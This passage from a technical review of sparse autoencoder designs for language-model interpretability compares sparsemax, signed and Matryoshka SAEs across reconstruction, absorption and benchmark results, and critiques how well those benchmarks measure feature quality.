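To find τ, the code sorts the scores and picks the largest group of top scores that all stay positive after the subtraction. With scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, keeping the top two gives τ = (1.2 + 0.9 − 1)/2 = 0.55. The third score is below 0.55, so it becomes zero. A different set of three scores can give a different number of active latents.

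| Scores | τ | Output | Latents on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 2 |
| 2.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.43, 0.33, 0.23 | 3 |

The rule keeps one latent on when a single score dominates and several on when their scores are similar. It treats each input separately, unlike BatchTopK. The training loss is only the reconstruction error, with no λ or k to set.

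Sparsemax is a ReLU with an input-dependent shift, so it subtracts the same τ from every active latent, as soft thresholding does. Because the weights add up to 1, the reconstruction is a weighted average of the decoder vectors and can't be longer than the longest of them. The number of active latents also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the first list of scores by four gives 4.8, 3.6 and 0.4, and only one latent stays on. Without normalisation, a longer activation vector therefore tends to get fewer active latents than a shorter one pointing in the same direction.

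The design also changes the encoder. It treats the input as a query in an attention step and computes each latent's encoder row and decoder direction from one shared vector through learned projections.

The team trained it and five older designs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with 1 billion tokens. These are the normalised errors on OpenWebText for the three best, with k = 32 for TopK and BatchTopK.

| Latents | TopK | BatchTopK | Sparsemax |
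|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 6,144 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| 12,288 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| 24,576 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.039 |

Sparsemax has the lowest error at every size, but the text tables give no L0 for it. The sparsemax SAE could be using far more than 32 latents per token, so these results don't show that it is the better design. JumpReLU's error, about 0.05 at every size, is also lower than TopK's and BatchTopK's at two sizes.

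The errors look unreliable. Gao and colleagues found that error falls steadily as a dictionary grows, but here the sparsemax error grows more than sevenfold when the dictionary doubles from 3,072 to 6,144 latents. At 6,144 latents, the TopK baseline changed the language model's loss by about 1.8. OpenAI's released TopK SAE for layer 6 of the same model, also with k = 32, raises it by only 0.114, according to Yin and colleagues' measurements. Something probably went wrong in training or evaluation at some of these sizes.

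### One latent for two opposite directions

The functions above never output a negative value, which is why dense latents come in opposite pairs. AbsTopK keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so one latent can replace a pair. Zhu and colleagues tested it on four language models and reported that it beat TopK and JumpReLU in fidelity and on seven probing and steering tasks. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK had a higher reconstruction error than TopK on Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2. The results may conflict because of differences in training.

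*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by a team at Amazon Web Services, combines signed values with learned thresholds. Let t be the input's projection on the latent's decoder direction, and let π = αt + β be its gate score. In the simplest version, the latent's value is

$$f = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(g\,t+b) & \text{if } \pi > \delta\\ -\mathrm{ReLU}(-g\,t+b) & \text{if } \pi < -\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

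With α = g = 1, β = b = 0 and δ = 1, projections of 2.5, 0.6 and −1.8 give values of 2.5, 0 and −1.8. As in a Gated SAE, the sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, and an auxiliary reconstruction with a frozen decoder trains the gate. Without that auxiliary term, about two latents fired per token regardless of the sparsity weight, and 98% of latents were dead.

The team first gave each side its own threshold and scale. Separate thresholds added nothing, since shifting the gate bias β has the same effect. Tying the scales as well barely changed the variance explained (0.719, against 0.717 with everything separate), so the team recommends the simpler version.

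The main test compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to Gated SAEs with 32,768, at an L0 of 64 with three random seeds. The table gives the signed SAE's result minus the Gated SAE's, first for variance explained and then for the share of dead latents.

| Model and site | Variance explained, against Gated at double width | Variance explained, against Gated at equal width | Dead share, against Gated at double width |
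|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | +0.017 | −74 points |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 | −35 points |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.001 | 0.000 | −54 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | +0.013 | −82 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −0.006 | −62 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 | −41 points |

The signed SAE matched a Gated SAE of twice its width, but at some sites most of the wider SAE's latents were dead. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, 74% of the Gated SAE's latents were dead, leaving about 8,600 alive. Nearly all of the signed SAE's 16,384 latents were alive, so it had more live latents than the Gated SAE. The Gated baseline relied on resampling, and a training recipe that left fewer latents dead might have closed the gap between the two designs.

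The signed function may itself keep latents alive. A latent whose scores are far below zero on every input is dead under a one-sided rule, but under a two-sided rule it can fire with a negative value and get a gradient. At the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B, where reconstruction improved most, 77% of latents fired often enough in both directions for the team to measure each side separately, compared with 8% at that model's residual stream.

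### A collapse when the thresholds start to train

The collapse described in the section on dead latents happened at the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, the signed SAE explained none of the variance on average. In the worst case, replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the language model's loss from 3.15 to 10.25, close to the 11.76 from zeroing them. The SAEs with an L0 above about 270 did not collapse.

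To find the cause, the team reviewed the training records of every run at that site, including abandoned pilots. The recipe holds the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps. In the collapsing runs, the error typically rose sharply about eight steps after the thresholds began to train. Twelve new runs also collapsed, whether the thresholds started training immediately, after 40,000 steps or after 80,000. A weaker auxiliary loss didn't help.

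The remedy, resetting the thresholds of resampled latents, is best supported at 16,384 latents, where all 48 full-length SAEs with resets and small starting thresholds stayed stable. The evidence is weaker at 32,768 latents, where two pilots with resets have records covering at most half the usual length. Neither pilot had a collapse, but reconstruction still degraded in 4 of their 16 SAEs.

SAEs with half the width (16,384 latents) also collapsed without resets. The best starting threshold seems to depend on the site as well. A value of 0.001 worked with resets on SmolLM3-3B, but without resets on the MLP output of Pythia-1B, it raised the share of dead latents from 0.8% to 27%.

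### Evidence beyond reconstruction

In the only check of the Rational SAE, Yin and colleagues trained classifiers for eight labelled text tasks on all the latents of one ReLU teacher on Pythia-160M, and on all the latents of its upgraded copy. The average accuracy was 93.69% for the teacher and 93.71% for the copy. This only rules out a large loss of information, because a classifier that can combine 16,384 latents would probably do well even if few of them meant anything individually. Yin and colleagues do not claim that the upgrade improves interpretability.

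The sparsemax team went further, but only on images. They trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. For each class, they picked the latents that fired most often on its images, rebuilt CLIP's activations from those latents alone, and had CLIP classify the images from the rebuilt activations. Averaged over 11 datasets, sparsemax did best at every number of latents they tried. On ImageNet, its accuracy with one latent per class was 10.9%, against 5.6% for the best older design. With fifty latents per class, its accuracy was 59.9%, against 58.5% for BatchTopK.

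Most of that gain over ReLU came from the activation function. With ten latents per class, an ordinary ReLU SAE reached 22.2%, the same SAE with sparsemax reached 39.7%, and the full design reached 42.1%. With fifty per class, however, sparsemax in an ordinary SAE reached 55.3%, below both TopK and BatchTopK. The training set had only 2.6 million image patches, which may have hurt the designs that learn slowly.

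On the monosemanticity score, sparsemax averaged 0.35, compared with 0.16 for ReLU, 0.12 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for TopK, although ReLU left less of the variance unexplained (9.8% against 12.9%). The team also retrained the TopK designs with k = 24, the average number of latents that sparsemax used on ImageNet. On a dataset of food photographs, BatchTopK did slightly better with k = 24 than with k = 32 in all five tests, while TopK did better in three and worse in two. These results don't show that 24 is the right choice, because they compare it with only one other value.

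The Sign-Aware paper's blinded audit is the most direct test of how the meanings of a latent's positive and negative activations relate. Its two language-model judges agreed on 135 of 150 latents, and only 2 of those had clearly opposite meanings on the two sides. The two sides were unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for random pairings of latents. This happens because the training loss rewards putting any two features that rarely occur together on one latent, whatever they mean.

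Pushing a latent in opposite directions still had largely opposite effects on the model. The team pushed 146 latents to strongly positive and negative values and compared the changes in next-token probabilities. They scored each latent by the negative of the correlation between the two changes, so 1 means exactly opposite effects, and the average was 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49 because pushing either way had similar effects. Pairs of near-opposite Gated latents also scored below zero. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99, so the opposite effects seem to come from signed values in general rather than from the two-sided threshold.

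All of these results come from small models. The largest model Yin and colleagues tested was Gemma 2 2B, and the sparsemax team used only GPT-2 small for text. The Sign-Aware team tested one middle layer in each of two models, the larger being SmolLM3-3B. The collapse on SmolLM3-3B didn't occur on Pythia-1B, so a recipe that is stable on one small model may not work on a larger one.

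## Does a better reconstruction at the same sparsity mean better features?

A better reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably mean better features. Gao and colleagues imagined an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent, which would beat every other design on a sparsity-fidelity curve but explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues use the same case to argue that a good curve is necessary but not sufficient. Nobody trains such an SAE, but a milder version of the problem appears at ordinary widths, where training can lower the reconstruction error by learning the wrong directions.

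### When the true dictionary loses

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed on artificial data with known features that an SAE can mix correlated features together when its L0 is too low. Their smallest example had five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One of the five, the shared feature, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the shared feature's direction. When the shared feature was negatively correlated with the others, those latents picked up a negative amount of it. With an L0 below 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the true features.

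Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter".

Their proof includes a case small enough to check by hand. Features A and B are perpendicular and have strength 1. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE has two latents and can use only one per input. The table compares three dictionaries, with every direction scaled to length one.

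| The two latent directions | Error when A is alone | Error when A and B occur | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 A + 0.4 B, and B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| A, and A + B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof compares the top two rows, where the tilted dictionary does much better. The dictionary in the bottom row does better still because it has a separate latent for the combination.

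Suppose features A and B are present with strengths 2 and 1, but B's latent is left out. The squared error is 1. Tilting A's direction towards B by 0.1 reduces it to 0.63, but adds an error of 0.04 on inputs where A occurs alone. With a tilt one tenth as large, the reduction is about a tenth as large and the added error a hundredth as large. So some tilt lowers the loss however rarely B gets left out, and the true dictionary is not a local minimum.

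This argument predicts a positive tilt towards any feature that sometimes gets left out, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between anticorrelated ones. The SAE in the proof has no biases, which may account for the difference. A trained SAE's decoder bias can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. A latent then only has to correct for how much the feature's average on the inputs where the latent fires differs from its overall average. This correction has the same sign as the correlation between the two features.

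A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, randomly correlated, with a true L0 of 11. SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was affected. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, whereas an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, which is 79% higher. The SAE built from the true features had the higher error at every L0 below 11, so it would look worse on a sparsity-fidelity curve. A training method that found the true features could therefore lose the comparison to one that did not.

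### Is there a right L0?

According to these results, L0 has a correct value, at least in toy data, whereas on a sparsity-fidelity curve it is a matter of preference. Some training methods reach that value without it being set in advance. Anthropic's version of JumpReLU tends to do so in toy models, and by one practitioner's account, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty do so even more consistently. A likely reason is that toy features are either clearly present or absent, so once an SAE has learned them, lowering L0 further means dropping real features, which raises the error sharply. Features in a language model may not be so clearly present or absent.

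Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 in real models by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latent directions become more alike when many of them contain a piece of the same feature. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents whose directions each contain 0.3 of a shared feature have a cosine of 0.09, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine below 0.02. In the toy data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

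They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks, where a classifier could use only a few latents, peaked at about the same L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated that the best L0 was 200 to 250, but most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

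The evidence suggests that most published SAEs, with an L0 below 200, are too sparse, but it does not establish a single true L0. The similarity curve for Gemma's layer 5 was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so it rules out low values better than it identifies the best one. The right value also depends on the SAE's width. In the toy data, an SAE with 25 latents for 50 features did best at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were present. Even at that L0, its latents contained pieces of the features it had no room for.

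Different latents may also need different amounts of sparsity. At layer 12, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing at high L0. This is some evidence that separate thresholds help, and comparing reconstruction error at low L0 would miss it.

### Feature absorption

Even an SAE with enough active latents can lower its L0 by leaving a general latent off when a more specific one fires. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE could use one latent for "mammal" and another for "pig", and both would fire on a token about a pig. It could instead add the "mammal" direction to the pig latent and leave the mammal latent off. The reconstruction is the same and L0 falls by one. This is feature absorption, shown in the bottom row of the table above, where A is "mammal" and B is "pig".

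The mammal latent then looks like a mammal detector but has unexplained gaps. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them but fails on an arbitrary 5%, which other latents have absorbed. Anyone who uses the latent to find or remove the feature would miss those words. The sparsity rules in all the earlier designs reward absorption, because they count or limit active latents regardless of what they represent.

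Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address this by training several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest contains the first few latents, and each larger one adds more. Each must reconstruct the input on its own. With the four sizes used in *SynthSAEBench*, the loss, apart from a term that revives dead latents, is

$$L = \sum_{m\,\in\,\{128,\,512,\,2048,\,4096\}} \lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

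where x̂_m is the copy built from the first m latents. Suppose the mammal latent is in the smallest dictionary and the pig latent is only in the larger ones. On a token about a pig, let both features have strength 1 and be perpendicular.

| How the SAE represents the pig | Latents on | Error of the full dictionary | Error of the smallest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal latent and pig latent | 2 | 0 | 1 |
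| Pig latent only, with "mammal" absorbed | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The ordinary loss differs between these solutions only because absorption leaves room for another active latent. The nested loss penalizes absorption, because the smallest dictionary has no pig latent and must use the mammal latent to represent the pig. This pushes general features into the early latents and specific ones into the later ones. The penalty applies only between levels, so two latents that first appear in the same level can still absorb one another.

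The extra terms also explain why Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than ordinary SAEs. Ordinary training optimizes all the latents together to reconstruct the input with the full dictionary, while Matryoshka training has to balance that reconstruction against those from the smaller dictionaries.

### Eight measures instead of one

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs for SAEBench to test whether the sparsity-fidelity curve predicts results on other measures: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka (with BatchTopK) and P-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to L0. They trained the SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to about 1,000. The table lists the eight measures and shows where Matryoshka did best among the widest Gemma SAEs, mainly at an L0 between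 40 and 200.

| Measure | What it tests | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the SAE's copy | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it | No |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can detect a labelled concept, such as sentiment | Yes |
| Absorption | Whether the latents for a first letter miss words that start with it | Yes |
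| Spurious correlation removal | Whether zeroing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | Yes |
| RAVEL | Whether edits can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but little else | No |

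At an L0 below 100, the designs ranked on loss recovered, from best to worst, were BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka, though fifth on this measure, was the best on five of the other seven, and it led by around 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. P-annealing also beat Gated on absorption, even though Gated was ahead on reconstruction.

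Reconstruction at a given sparsity still helps identify the weakest design. ReLU SAEs reconstructed worst, and they also did worse than every other design on absorption, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL. The exception is sparse probing, where the best scores came from wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200.

The conflict became clearer as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design, but absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Spurious correlation removal got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka. Part of the decline in spurious correlation removal could come from zeroing a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied that number.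 They suspect that wide dictionaries split a concept over too many latents.

Matryoshka's lead often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and on Pythia-160M it had no advantage on spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small may not represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work. The designs differed little on sparse probing. On several of the tasks, methods that don't use an SAE did better than any SAE, so the design that does best on SAEBench is not necessarily the best method for a given task.

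The best L0 also depends on the measure. Latents tended to be easier to interpret at a low L0, while results on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that about 200 was best for probing the same model, although their probes could use more latents at once.

### What interpretability ratings can detect

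Human ratings of whether latents make sense seem the most direct test of feature quality, and they have shown almost no difference between the better designs. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared 81 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, covering three designs (Gated, TopK and JumpReLU), three layers, three sites and three levels of sparsity. Five people each rated one latent from every SAE, without knowing its design, by answering yes, maybe or no to whether it mostly had a single meaning. Ratings were similar for all three designs.

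This gives only 135 ratings per design. If raters said yes to about half the latents in each design, the study could easily miss a true difference of less than about 12 percentage points. It rules out a large loss of interpretability from the newer activation functions but not a modest one. A large loss was the worry at the time.

The team also had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, score 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs by the description-and-prediction method that Cunningham and colleagues used. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but scores varied far more within each design than between the two. Latents from a randomly initialised SAE scored markedly worse, though clearly above zero. The test was lenient because Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions.

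Both ratings start from examples that activate a latent, so they can show that it fires for one reason, but not that it fires whenever that reason applies. A mammal latent that doesn't fire on pigs would still look perfectly interpretable. This may be why SAEBench found large differences in absorption between designs that people had rated equally interpretable.

### Data with known features

Nobody can check a latent against the true feature in a real model. *SynthSAEBench*, which first appeared in February 2026, makes this possible with artificial data that is closer to a language model's activations than earlier toy examples were. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and each feature is present on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs. About two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does. The true L0 is 34. The SAEs have 4,096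 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

The benchmark matches each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and scores how well the latent detects that feature. This F1 score is high only if the latent fires on most inputs that contain the feature and on few that don't. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and the closest match between latent and feature directions, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close to each other on every measure. The same pattern appeared on SAEBench, so noise in the real-model tests is less likely to explain it.

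However, Matryoshka's win depends partly on the benchmark's assumption that features form a hierarchy, since the Matryoshka loss suits such features. Changing the depth of the hierarchy and the strength of the correlations did not alter the ranking, but none of the tests removed the hierarchy altogether.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which have a stronger encoder, showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. They choose their latents with a step-by-step search, much like the one Rajamanoharan and colleagues used to test decoders. When the benchmark packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, every other design explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its latents matched the true features less well. With more overlap, the search finds more directions that happen to fit the remaining error,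 whether or not their features are present.

No SAE design came close to simple classifiers trained with the correct labels, which had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The data therefore contained enough information to detect these features, and it was built to satisfy the linear assumptions behind SAEs. The shortfall must come from the SAEs or their training, including the SAEs having too few latents to represent all the features.

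*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also first published in February 2026, found a different ranking on its own artificial data. The data packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 present at a time on average, and each SAE was given the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

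Designs with equal reconstruction therefore differed fivefold in recovery. However, this data is extremely crowded, with 20 features present in 100 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768 for *SynthSAEBench*. TopK again performed best when the team trained the four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data. The match in this table is the average similarity between true directions and their closest learned ones.

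| Design | Variance explained, k = 20 | Match, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Match, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka ranks last here but first in the benchmark's own results on the same data. The two teams used different training recipes and different ways of matching features. The benchmark's Matryoshka SAEs also had a separate term to revive dead latents in each nested dictionary, which helped considerably at low L0. The cause of the disagreement is unknown, so neither ranking is secure. In this table, the designs also rank in almost the same order on reconstruction and recovery, so the curve is not always misleading.

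TopK's match is also better at k = 100 than at k = 20, although 100 is about three times the true L0. This is consistent with the finding that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high, but not with the idea that features are best recovered at the true L0.

### Do trained autoencoders beat partly random ones?

The same paper tested whether the usual measures can distinguish a trained SAE from one in which a key part is random. It trained ordinary and restricted versions of SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One restricted version froze the decoder at random directions, another froze the encoder instead, and a third kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

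| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder stays near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The version that stayed near its random start scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The score is a language model's accuracy at picking out which texts activate a latent, so guessing would give 0.5. The paper concludes that the partly random SAEs match trained ones, and that passing the standard tests is not good evidence that an SAE has found real features.

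The word "match" overstates the paper's results. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL, across two models, three layers and two designs. Some of the ties are weak evidence that the versions perform equally, because every version's RAVEL score fell between about 0.48 and 0.53 on two of the three layers.

The restricted versions are also less random than they sound. A random starting point is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Chance alone would give about 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions. A random start is vanishingly unlikely to land within the allowed distance of a given feature, as the paper calculates, but a latent can align with the feature far better than chance without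 reaching it. With a tighter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31, probing accuracy was 0.637 and the RAVEL score was 0.681.

The encoder matters even more for probing and automated interpretability, because these tests depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a random decoder and a trained encoder can still learn sensible firing patterns. The frozen encoder is therefore a fairer control for these tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, and its probing accuracy of 0.638 is no better than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from the raw residual stream at the same layer. The fully trained SAE reached 0.721, which is a real improvement but a small one for so much training.

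The paper considers the objection that SAEs might represent a concept with a group of latents rather than one. It reports that when the classifier could use five latents, trained SAEs still had only a small lead, between 3.0% and 7.9% over the best restricted version. This only partly answers the objection, because five latents out of 74,000 is still a small group, and the restricted versions had trained parts of their own.

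The baselines show that a high interpretability or probing score means little without a control. Of the measures compared, variance explained most consistently separated trained SAEs from restricted ones. It can indicate that an SAE has learned something, but the toy results show that it does not measure whether the SAE has learned the right directions.

### Reading the neurons instead

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that most neurons can be understood without a dictionary, and that bad tools and poor explanations had made them look polysemantic. On this view, the well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts detects pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, whereas in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The newsletter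 thezvi quotes an estimate of roughly 90% for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but warns that the rise from 1.7% is not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote several of the SAE papers above, worries that explaining some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture.
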